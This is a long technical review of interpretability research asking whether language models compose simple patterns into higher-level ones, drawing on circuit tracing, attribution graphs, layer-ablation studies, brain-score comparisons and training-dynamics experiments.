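The later head puts nearly all its attention on "Quill", so it copies that token's identity and makes "Quill" more likely to come next. The head depends on the earlier head's records, as composition requires. Without them, it could find the first "Captain" but not the word after it.

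In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small, trained attention-only models. The models then benefited much less from earlier text, measured by how much better they predicted the 500th token than the 50th. The researchers also changed the architecture so that attention could match on the preceding token without an earlier head's help. This allowed one-layer models to form induction heads, which they otherwise couldn't do. These results are strong evidence that the earlier head matters because it records the previous token, although the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

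An induction head needs only two layers, yet it can copy from a sentence pages earlier, which is farther than most grammatical patterns reach. This is another case in which the number of layers a computation needs does not correspond to the length of text it covers.

Other circuits build on this kind of copying. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) studies how a small model continues "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter". The model first detects particular number tokens, such as "3", and then represents the number in a way that also covers "Three" and "iii". In layer 3, some attention features respond to the repetition, and others advance a number or letter to the next in its sequence. Together they activate a feature in layer 5 that turns "3" into "4" in lists like this. This is a clear example of a model building patterns out of other patterns in text, though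 the example is very local.

### Agreement across a relative clause

A model that misjudges where the relative clause begins or ends in a sentence like "The ferry that the islanders love carries the mail" will often pick the wrong verb form, as *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) explains. Marks and colleagues traced how Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, picks the right one.

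They trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations and compared pairs of inputs that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. For each input, they measured the model's preference for one verb form over the other, m, as a difference in log-probability. The effect of a feature a is then

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

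This is activation patching for a single feature, where a_patch is the feature's value on the other input. Running it for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients. They estimated the effects of features on one another in a similar way and used those estimates to draw the connections.

The resulting circuit has two pathways. In the first, features at the subject detect whether it is singular or plural and promote any verb form that matches. The second starts with the same features but adds others that respond to the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase. Attention then carries the subject's number to the last word of that clause or phrase, where further features promote the matching verb form.

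Removing a few of the most important features from the circuits eliminated the model's preference for the correct verb. Hundreds of individual neurons had to be removed to get the same effect. The model therefore uses these features. However, the features were selected by importance, regardless of what they detected, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from removing clause detectors rather than number detectors.

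The circuit also leaves most of the behaviour unexplained. To measure this, the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where m(C) is the preference with only the circuit intact, m(M) is the full model's, and m(∅) is what remains when everything is averaged. The circuit they describe in detail has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. If the full model favoured the right verb by 4.0 and the averaged model by nothing, this circuit would favour it by only 0.84. They kept it small so that people could label every node. They also report that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the model's performance across their agreement tasks, so this particular circuit did unusually badly or the figures aren't quite comparable. (They measured faithfulness from layer 2 onwards,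 because earlier features tend to respond to specific words that may not appear in the test sentences.)

The clause detectors may not represent grammar, either. Some of them respond to relative pronouns such as "that", which English lets writers leave out, as in "The ferry the islanders love carries the mail". A feature that depended on the word "that" would miss this clause. The circuit for relative clauses also shares over 85% of its features with the one for prepositional phrases such as "near the cars". The model may represent only that something has interrupted the sentence, which is enough for this task and requires much less than a parse tree.

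*RelP* (2025) estimated effects differently and also found sparse feature circuits for these agreement tasks. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studied the larger Pythia-1B and found that a single attention head in layer 13 moves most of the information about grammatical number to the position where the model predicts the verb. The part of layer 0 that processes each token separately may build the number feature, and the rest of the circuit mainly moves it. Some neurons near the output then make the correct verb more likely, while others make it less likely.

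If this description is right, subject-verb agreement requires the model to build fewer abstract features than people often assume. The model represents "ferry" as singular as soon as it has processed the word, and the later layers only have to pass that information to the verb. So a circuit can span a dozen layers even if its last feature is no more abstract than its first.

The parts of a circuit don't always build on one another. Marks and colleagues found that Pythia-70M uses one mechanism to predict "to" straight after a verb or adjective, as in "remember to" or "excited to", and another when an object comes in between, as in "asked us to". Both mechanisms affect the output in the last layer, but they don't fully intersect, so the model seems to be adding patterns together more than building one from another.

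### Attribution graphs

Larger models need a different tool. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, by building a more readable substitute for part of it. The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder is related to a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding an activation, it predicts the output of the part of each layer that works on tokens separately.

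For a given prompt, an attribution graph shows which of these features were active at which tokens, and how strongly each one directly raised or lowered the activity of others. The researchers remove connections that matter little, then group related features by hand. Because the graph describes the substitute model, they test it by changing the same features in the original model.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features in the original model also weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with features for California made it answer "Sacramento". The answer therefore depended on the intermediate step, although the graph also contained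 a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like this in almost every prompt they studied. To add 36 and 59, for example, the model uses one pathway to estimate that the answer is near 92 and another to work out that it ends in 5, then combines the results to get 95. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 also appeared in unexpected contexts. For example, it helped predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal, because the year before the journal was founded ended in 9. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model can evidently reuse an intermediate result in different settings, which is one of the main advantages of composition.

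Some parts of a computation can also change independently. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, the researchers could swap the operation (opposite for synonym), the word ("small" for "hot") or the language without changing the other two. An author's voice might work as language does here, influencing which words the model chooses together with the meaning. This is only an analogy, because the researchers did not trace an author's voice.

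Hanna and Ameisen ran a stricter test of composition in the Qwen-3 models that choose "an" before "accountant". They tested whether planning features, such as the one for "accountant", raise the probability of "an" directly or through other features. They changed the planning features while freezing the rest, which blocked any indirect effect. The changes had much less effect than without the freezing, so the planning features seem to act partly through other features that promote "a" or "an".

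### Planning a rhyme

The best-known attribution graph traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them, and they in turn promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

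When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

The planned word also affected the words before it. In the original couplet, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which made "like" more likely in the middle of the line. Later features are still computed from earlier ones here, but a feature for a single word helps determine the structure of the sentence, which is the reverse of the order one would expect in a simple hierarchy.

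Other models mostly don't work this way. Hanna and Ameisen traced the couplet "Fury burns where calm once stayed / Hope flickers where the shadows laid" in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3. About halfway through the second line, features that represent nearing the end of a line of poetry became active. These directed attention back to the end of the first line, which activated features for the sound of "stayed" that eventually led to "laid". The circuit joins patterns of different sizes by combining the poem's layout with the sound of a word. When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the new second line was no better suited to that rhyme than the old one had been. The features therefore influenced the sound but did little to prepare the sentence for it.

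*Where's the Plan?* compared larger open models and found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. But replacing the activations there with those from a poem with a different rhyme changed the new line's rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The line took the other poem's rhyme up to 63% of the time, though this estimate comes from just five pairs of prompts. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B instead kept using the rhyme word itself throughout the line.

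*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), the most thorough attempt to reproduce the original result in small models, tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word's feature at the line break had a strong effect, but not on the rhyme. With one set of features for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "around" was the injected word and "out" still rhymed with the original poem.

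Because these features might not have included the plan, Jacopin also copied all of the model's activations at the line break, at every layer, from a poem that was identical except for the rhyme word. The new line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the original finding applies rather than a refutation, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is much larger than the model tested here. That seems fair, but it also means that the most striking example of planning may not apply to language models in general.

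### From one word to a whole text

The published graphs are a selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Each graph has error nodes for the difference between the substitute and the real model, but nobody can interpret them. The method also takes the model's attention weights as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another without explaining why attention went there. In the example about opposites, one crucial step worked by changing where attention went, and the graph did not show it.

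Jacopin applied the same procedure to different sets of features, and the largest effects it could produce differed by more than six orders of magnitude. These effects depended more on the transcoder than on the model. A weak connection in a graph may therefore be due more to poor features than to a lack of composition.

Labels are another source of error, because people have usually decided what each feature means by looking at examples. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step by grouping features by the inputs that affect them and the outputs they affect. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a language model to group features based on their descriptions. Their system found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas. They then annotated 1,000 graphs for completions of Wikipedia text and had a model flag the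 interesting ones for people to review. This is a better way to look for unexpected structure than starting from a clever example, but selecting interesting graphs doesn't show how common they are.

Each of these graphs usually explains a single next word, though *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and combines the results into a graph for each sentence. A paragraph's organisation affects many words a little, and an author's voice affects nearly all of them, so tracing one word at a time may never reveal either.

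Hanna and Ameisen suggest getting around this by tracing back from a direction in the activations instead of from a word. They have in mind behaviours such as refusing a request, but one could also trace back from a steering direction for the ferry writer. If voice is built from the other levels, the strongest paths into that direction should pass through features for paragraph structure, which should depend on features for sentence structure. If voice is a list of habits, the graph should instead show many short paths that meet only at the end, starting from commas, "so" and short flat statements.

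## Removing and reordering layers, and comparison with the brain

Circuit tracing follows one computation at a time. A cruder test of the whole network is to delete a layer, or run the layers in the wrong order, and measure how much worse the network performs. In language models, the damage is severe at the first layer and sometimes at the last, but surprisingly small in between. If each layer builds on the one before, we would expect severe damage at every layer.

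### Routes around the layers

The residual stream comes from image networks in which each block of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. With two blocks, f₁ and f₂, an input y₀ becomes

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

Information can reach the output by four routes: past both blocks, through f₁ only, through f₂ only, or through f₁ and then f₂. Only the last route composes the two functions. Each extra block doubles the number of routes, so n blocks give 2ⁿ. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, argued that residual networks work more like a large collection of shallower networks than like one deep network.

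Researchers trained a 110-layer network with 54 blocks to classify small photographs, then deleted blocks without retraining it. Deleting almost any single block made no noticeable difference to accuracy. In a 15-layer network without skip connections, which let data bypass a block, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, because the only route ran through that layer. Deleting 10 of the 54 blocks raised the error from about 6% to about 20%, still far below the 90% that guessing would give. Shuffling the blocks also raised the error gradually.

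Veit and colleagues then measured how much of the training signal travelled along routes of each length. Nearly all of it came through routes of 5 to 17 blocks, although most routes pass through 19 to 35. A network trained with only 23 randomly chosen blocks at a time had an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training.

But the important routes are only relatively shallow. Each block contains two layers, so these routes are 10 to 34 layers deep, while Zeiler and Fergus found the whole progression from edges to dogs in a network of eight layers. The routes also aren't fully separate, because f₂ is non-linear, so applying it to a sum is not the same as applying it to each part and adding the results. Littwin and Wolf (2016) also argued in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* that the collection shifts towards deeper routes during training.

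Replacing depth with width tests the argument directly. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block. Its error was 6.42%, compared with 6.37% and 6.61% for two 110-layer networks with the same number of parameters. An 8-layer version did worse, at 7.37%. So on this task, width could replace most of the depth, but probably not all of it.

### Stages of inference

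Transformers proved similarly robust. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) repeated the deletion test on one and found that only the first layer was crucial.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran a broader version on eight GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. They deleted each layer in turn, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, and compared the predictions with the intact model's on a million tokens of text. The altered models kept 72 to 95% of the original accuracy. That range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or moving it made the model's predictions nearly uniform across tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect on Pythia but not on GPT-2.

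In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. A layer's contribution is therefore still useful when it comes a step early or late, which would be surprising if each layer depended on a finished result from the one before.

The damage from removing the first layer is weak evidence for a hierarchy. Lad and colleagues regard that layer as an extension of the stored token vectors. In Pythia, the part of the layer that processes each token separately receives only that token. Without the first layer, the rest of the network receives input unlike any it received in training, so the failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost a foundation of simple patterns.

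They used these results and some further measurements to propose four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Attention in early layers favours the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features from the context | Probes improve, but the model makes little progress towards a prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and peak about 85% of the way up |
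| Residual sharpening | Removes features and candidates that are no longer useful | Neurons that suppress tokens are most common in the last few layers |

The evidence about progress towards a prediction comes from the logit lens. A model's final step converts the residual stream into token probabilities, and the logit lens applies that step to the stream at an earlier layer. This estimates what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing.

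These stages are a kind of depth hierarchy, but only the second resembles "patterns, then patterns of patterns". Lad and colleagues say that features in the second stage move from syntactic to semantic, but they rely on earlier studies for this claim. The last two stages prepare a choice of word, which is consistent with the inventories that found the final layers filled with features for output words. Lad and colleagues also warn that the stages overlap and that their averages over many tokens may hide what happens to particular kinds of token.

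Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, describe a similar process as guessing and then refining. In early layers, the logit lens mostly shows very common tokens, which later layers replace with tokens that suit the context. The early "guesses" may partly reflect the method, since early layers don't have to store information in the form that the final step can read. The pattern therefore may not mean that the model starts with word frequencies and moves up to meaning.

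### Middle layers out of order

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) removed or reordered many layers at once. They compare the middle layers to painters on an assembly line, each of whom adds a few strokes to a canvas or passes it on. If the painters share a style, the line should still work when some of them are missing or in a different order.

Their main tests used the 32-layer Llama2-7B and a 24-layer BERT. They left the Llama weights unchanged and scored the model on science questions, common sense, word prediction and mathematical word problems. The table lists the alterations from most to least harmful overall.

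| Alteration | What happens to the middle layers |
|---|---|
| Repeat | Copies of the centre layer replace all of them |
| Skip | The model leaves them out |
| Parallel | All of them process the same input, and the model averages their outputs |
| Reverse | They run from last to first |
| Random order | They run in a shuffled order |
| Looped parallel | Like parallel, but the average goes through them again, three times in all |

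Repeating one layer was much worse than having no middle layers, so the middle layers must do different work. Much of that work doesn't depend on a strict order, since even running the layers in reverse order was better than skipping them. The activations in the middle layers were also similar to one another, and clearly different from those in the first few layers and the last one or two. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2, while Pythia-6.9B was more affected by changes to its layers, especially to their order.

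Looping may improve results because a second pass lets layers use each other's output, which would be evidence for composition. Sun and colleagues suggest that a layer may work like a painter who adds wheels only once there is a car body on the canvas. But looping may also simply make up for averaging, which shrinks each layer's contribution to a tenth when ten layers run in parallel. The best number of loops grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, as this second explanation predicts.

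Order mattered most for mathematics. In one problem, someone bought three pairs each of shorts at $16.50, trousers at $22.50 and shoes at $42. The parallel version of the model set up all three multiplications correctly but got 50.50, 70.50 and 142 instead of 49.50, 67.50 and 126, perhaps because arithmetic needs intermediate results in a particular order.

Later work on pruning, which removes layers to reduce the computation a model needs, suggests that short-answer tests exaggerate how well models tolerate losing layers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that models keep over 80% of their accuracy on classification tasks after losing 20 to 25% of their layers, but not on tasks where they have to write out several steps of reasoning. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026), Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct without eight of its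 attention layers did about as well as the intact model on multiple-choice questions but failed when it had to generate text.

Errors accumulate as a model writes, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. If an altered model chose the same token as the original 95% of the time, independently at each step, it would reproduce a 25-token sentence only 28% of the time, though not every difference would be a mistake. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that a layer's apparent importance depends heavily on the measure used. Shallow layers mattered most for retrieval and for the probability the model assigned to given text, while middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning and generation.

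Having the model write is the relevant test for paragraph structure and voice, but these experiments didn't use it to measure either. A model with shuffled layers might still choose the right ending for a story but be unable to write the ferry passage. It might also write grammatical paragraphs without a distinct voice. Either result would be better evidence about the claim than a score on science questions.

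### More steps or smaller steps

Deeper models generally perform better. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked whether the extra layers compose more features or spread the same work over more steps, and concluded that the layers mostly spread the work.

Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematical word problems. Around the middle of the network, each layer's contribution to the residual stream became much smaller relative to the stream itself, and it recovered only in the last few layers. The researchers then skipped one layer at a time and measured how the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed these outputs a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little, though both affected the current prediction about equally. Skipping a second-half layer only for earlier tokens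 had almost no effect on later ones.

So the later layers do useful work, but mostly on the current word and mostly independently of each other. This counts somewhat against any version of the claim that places the highest-level patterns in the last layers. It is less of a problem for the idea that voice is a list of habits, such as preferring "so" to "therefore". That preference is a small adjustment among words that would all make sense, and late layers could make many such adjustments separately. Csordás and colleagues didn't study style, so this is only a possibility.

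They also tested whether the model relies on deeper layers for harder problems. For each problem, they averaged the positions of the layers that mattered, weighted by importance. This depth score didn't increase with the difficulty of mathematical problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. However, an average like this, as with the average layers in the BERT pipeline, can hide a change that affects only a few tokens.

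In another experiment, they trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. The larger model seemed to spread similar computation over more layers rather than use the extra layers for new, higher-level features, which should have made its last layers hard to predict from the smaller model. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, similarly found that the share of layers in effective use stays stable as models grow. They attribute the success of models that reason at length to the longer text those models write, not to deeper computation for each token.

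Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, put a number on the benefit of depth. They split a model's loss, its average prediction error, into parts that depend on its width m, its number of layers ℓ and its amount of training data D, plus a part that no model could remove:

$$\text{loss} = E + A\,m^{-a} + B\,\ell^{-b} + C\,D^{-c}$$

E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, A, B and C are constants, and a, b and c set how quickly the other parts shrink. Using about 200 data points from an older family of models, they estimated b at 1.2 ± 0.3. Doubling the number of layers therefore roughly halves the part of the loss that depends on depth. Averaging would produce a similar law, because if ℓ layers make the same estimate with independent errors, the squared error of their average is proportional to 1/ℓ.

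Liu and colleagues also measured how far each layer of Pythia-410M turned the residual stream. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers all turned it by similar small angles. They argue that if the layers worked by composition, simple inputs would need fewer layers and would stop changing early. The few tokens that did so were mostly the first in a document. In deeper models, each layer made a smaller change, and the changes made by neighbouring layers had little relation to each other. They conclude that most layers work like an ensemble, although the first and last may not.

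This is good evidence against a hierarchy in which every layer adds a new level. It is weaker evidence against composition in general, because an angle measures how much a layer changes the stream, not what it adds. A layer that marks a noun as plural could turn the stream by the same amount as one that registers a contrast between two clauses. A circuit such as an induction head needs only two layers, so a network could contain many short chains of layers that build on each other even if most of its layers mainly reduced error. Csordás and colleagues' maps of direct effects showed scattered pairs of layers that did this.

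Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) give the fullest reply in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*. They suspected that earlier studies had defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens. They used short family stories in which the model has to work out one relationship from a chain of 2 to 10 others. In a five-step story, Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is Stella's son, Jim is Gregory's son, Adrian is Jim's brother and Juan is Adrian's brother. The model has to give Juan's relationship to Kenneth in a single word, "grandson".

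Family words became readable with the logit lens about two-thirds of the way through each model. In several of the larger models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the correct answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference and generally answered badly. Activation patching also suggested that models start moving information between tokens in earlier layers when chains are longer.

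The effect was clearer after Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task by adjusting all the weights. Answers to harder problems then emerged in later layers, as one would expect from step-by-step composition. But these models lost their general ability to model language, and they did worse on chains longer than any in training. When the researchers adjusted only the attention weights, and only slightly, the models kept their general ability and handled longer chains, but their answers emerged at similar layers regardless of chain length.

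This makes an absolute version of the efficiency argument hard to defend. Transformers can use extra layers for extra steps, and some do so without special training. Csordás and colleagues found something similar in small models trained from scratch on mathematics, though they examined only four examples. Using layers this way may not help much in predicting ordinary text. Predicting every word on a page takes many kinds of knowledge at once, and Curth and colleagues suggest that this limits how many layers a model can devote to a long chain of steps.

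### Layers and brain regions

The split between outer and middle layers also appears in recent work that borrows from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain processes far more than a person is aware of, and only a small part becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied this idea to language models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache write in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), that the reportable representations lie "within a band of intermediate layers". This location fits a network that uses its last layers to prepare words, but it would be surprising in a network whose last layers held the highest level of a hierarchy.

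Other researchers compare the layers directly with the brain. They usually record brain activity while people listen to a story, and give the same text to a language model. For each layer, they fit a linear model that predicts activity in each brain region from the layer's activations, then test it on a part of the recording they held back. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the layer's brain score for that region.

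*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies that found an order that resembles a hierarchy. In 2022 Charlotte Caucheteux and colleagues compared GPT-2's stored word vectors with one of its deeper layers. The deeper layer's advantage over the word vectors was greater in brain regions that researchers associate with higher-level comprehension. In 2024 Kumar and colleagues reported that intermediate layers of BERT best predicted the primary auditory cortex, while deeper ones best predicted parts of the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes. Goldstein and colleagues (2025) found that later layers corresponded to later responses in the brain.

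Yang and colleagues tested this with recordings of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in a brain scanner: 49 in English, 35 in Mandarin and 28 in French. Each audiobook lasted just over an hour and a half. The researchers divided the brain into 416 regions and the recording into nine runs. They fitted their models to eight runs and predicted the ninth, repeating this until they had predicted every run. The activations came mainly from a 12-layer multilingual version of BERT.

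In all three languages, the model predicted activity across a wide and largely shared set of regions. But in most regions, most pairs of layers did not differ significantly in how well they predicted activity, and the best layer didn't shift steadily from early to late between auditory and higher-level areas. GPT-2 gave similar results. Mistral's layers differed more, though only in some regions and without a simple progression.

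Layers' activations became less similar the further apart the layers were, but their brain scores stayed much the same. Yang and colleagues think the scores depend largely on information about word meaning that persists from layer to layer. In keeping with this, BERT's activations didn't consistently predict brain activity better than a fixed vector for each word that ignores context, although they did predict some activity that the fixed vectors didn't.

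The study is seriously limited as a test of the scale hierarchy because the researchers gave BERT only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, so no layer could represent how the sentence fitted into its paragraph. The scanner also took one image every two seconds, long enough for several words, and averaging within regions could hide smaller differences. A lack of significant differences doesn't prove that the layers match the brain equally well. Still, the result makes it hard to treat the earlier ordering as a general fact about language models and brains.

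Even a reliable ordering would be indirect evidence for the claim. Suppose early layers best predicted brain regions that respond to the sound of "ferry", and late layers best predicted those that keep track of what is happening on the island. The situation on the island depends on everything earlier in the story and the sound of a word doesn't, so any system that gathers context gradually would show this order, whether or not it built its representation of the situation from its representation of sounds. The brain score measures only a correlation, so the brain and the model could be responding to the same property of the story by different means.

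## The order in which patterns appear during training

People often describe "patterns of patterns" as an order of learning, in which a network picks up letters and words first, then grammar, then style. The best-known example is a 2015 blog post by Andrej Karpathy, who trained a recurrent network on *War and Peace*, one character at a time, and had it write samples as it learned.

After 100 training steps, Karpathy's network wrote strings of letters separated by spaces. By step 300 it was using quotation marks and full stops, and by step 500 it could spell short words such as "we" and "His". It could spell longer words by step 1,200. At about step 2,000 it wrote "'Why do what that day,' replied Natasha". Karpathy says that topics, and other patterns longer than a word, appeared only much later.

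Samples like these reveal a pattern only if it is strong enough to change what the network writes. If a network can't spell "carries", its samples can't show whether it has learned anything about subject-verb agreement, so spelling will seem to come before grammar in any network that writes letter by letter. The samples are also poor evidence about authorial voice. The network was using Tolstoy's characters in dialogue before it could write a sensible sentence, but it was trained on only one book, so we can't separate what it learned about Tolstoy from what it learned about English.

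Researchers now save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and run the same test on each.

### Word frequencies, then word pairs

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested checkpoints of the Pythia models on two kinds of artificial text that contained only simple patterns. In the first, they drew each token at random according to its frequency in the training data. In the second, each token depended only on the one before it. A model that has learned only token frequencies should predict the first kind of text as well as any model can.

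The models' loss on both kinds of text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the low point came after roughly 130 to 540 million tokens, out of 300 billion in the full run. Loss on the random words always reached its low point before loss on the word pairs. Repeating the training with different random seeds made very little difference.

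The rise in loss suggests that the models had started using longer contexts, which don't help predict text this random. Belrose and colleagues speculate that more sophisticated features crowded out the simple statistics. They think the second fall came from in-context learning, in which a model uses the earlier part of a text to predict the rest. By step 1,000, the largest model's loss on random words was already falling slightly over the course of each text, and its loss on word pairs also fell this way after step 8,000.

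Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) showed in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that image networks also use simple statistics first. Belrose and colleagues later tested this by editing small photographs so that their pixels had the averages and correlations of a different class. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited photographs to that class, compared with 10% for guessing. Later in training, networks made this mistake much less often.

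The order in which language models learn their first patterns seems to be very general. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined over 1,400 checkpoints of models with three different architectures. Word frequency, the probability of short word sequences, and similarity in meaning to the context explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words. The influence of each changed over training in much the same way in every model. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that models may inevitably pass through a stage of predicting from short sequences.

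Grammar could matter more than the 98% suggests, because most of the variation is between common and rare words. A model's choice between "carries" and "carry" would hardly affect the total.

### A sudden change in attention

Grammar seems to appear much more abruptly. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained the 12-layer BERT from scratch several times and tracked how well its attention matched the grammatical links between words. Some attention heads come to specialise in one kind of link, such as the link between a verb and its object.

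In every run, this syntactic attention appeared in a short burst. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The loss dropped steeply throughout this period, from about step 20,000 to step 30,000 (2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens).

To find out whether the grammar depended on the attention, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

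$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

The sum covers every pair of grammatically linked words, and γ is the strongest attention weight between the two. A positive λ discourages the model from attending along grammatical links, and a negative λ encourages it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens. (The paper says 13 million, but that doesn't fit its batch size.)

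| Syntactic attention | Loss | Accuracy on grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Models that never developed syntactic attention didn't show the sudden improvement in grammar either. This is better evidence that the improvement depends on syntactic attention than most probing can provide, because the researchers changed what the model could learn instead of damaging a finished model. But 67% accuracy is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the model had other ways to judge many of the sentences. The penalty may also have hurt performance simply by hiding useful words, since a verb's object contains a lot of information about the verb whether or not the model represents grammar.

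Briefly suppressing syntactic attention helped the model slightly, though the advantage faded with longer training. During suppression, the loss had a separate, earlier drop at about step 6,000. Chen and colleagues think the model was learning a competing strategy, and suggest that suppression encourages it to treat the passage as an unordered bag of words. If they are right, a model can learn a pattern that covers a whole passage before it learns sentence structure. When they lifted the suppression before this drop, syntactic attention still developed. When they lifted it during the drop, the model ended up worse on every measure, and after much longer suppression the burst of syntactic attention never came.

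### Features followed over time

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) followed individual features in models with about a billion parameters. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary shared by several checkpoints, so they could take a feature found in one checkpoint and look for it in the others.

Pythia-1B's accuracy on subject-verb agreement was close to chance after 128 million tokens and over 90% after 4 billion. It seemed to learn agreement with irregular plurals such as "women" at around 1 billion, before agreement across an interrupting clause. The model still couldn't make verbs agree at about the time when the Pythia models best matched simple word statistics, which supports the first part of the popular story. OLMo-1B improved in stages, at about 2, 4 and 33 billion tokens. BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, improved sharply at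 6 billion, though by different amounts in different languages.

How abrupt these changes look depends on whether they are measured as a share of total training or by the proportional increase in data seen. Pythia-1B learned agreement in the first 1.4% of its training, but the amount of data it had seen grew thirtyfold in that time. BERT's change was abrupt by both measures, since it took only 50% more data.

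Bayazit and colleagues then estimated how much each feature contributed to correct agreement at each checkpoint. The table gives some features from Pythia-1B, with each feature's total effect divided among three checkpoints.

| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "Woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
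| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
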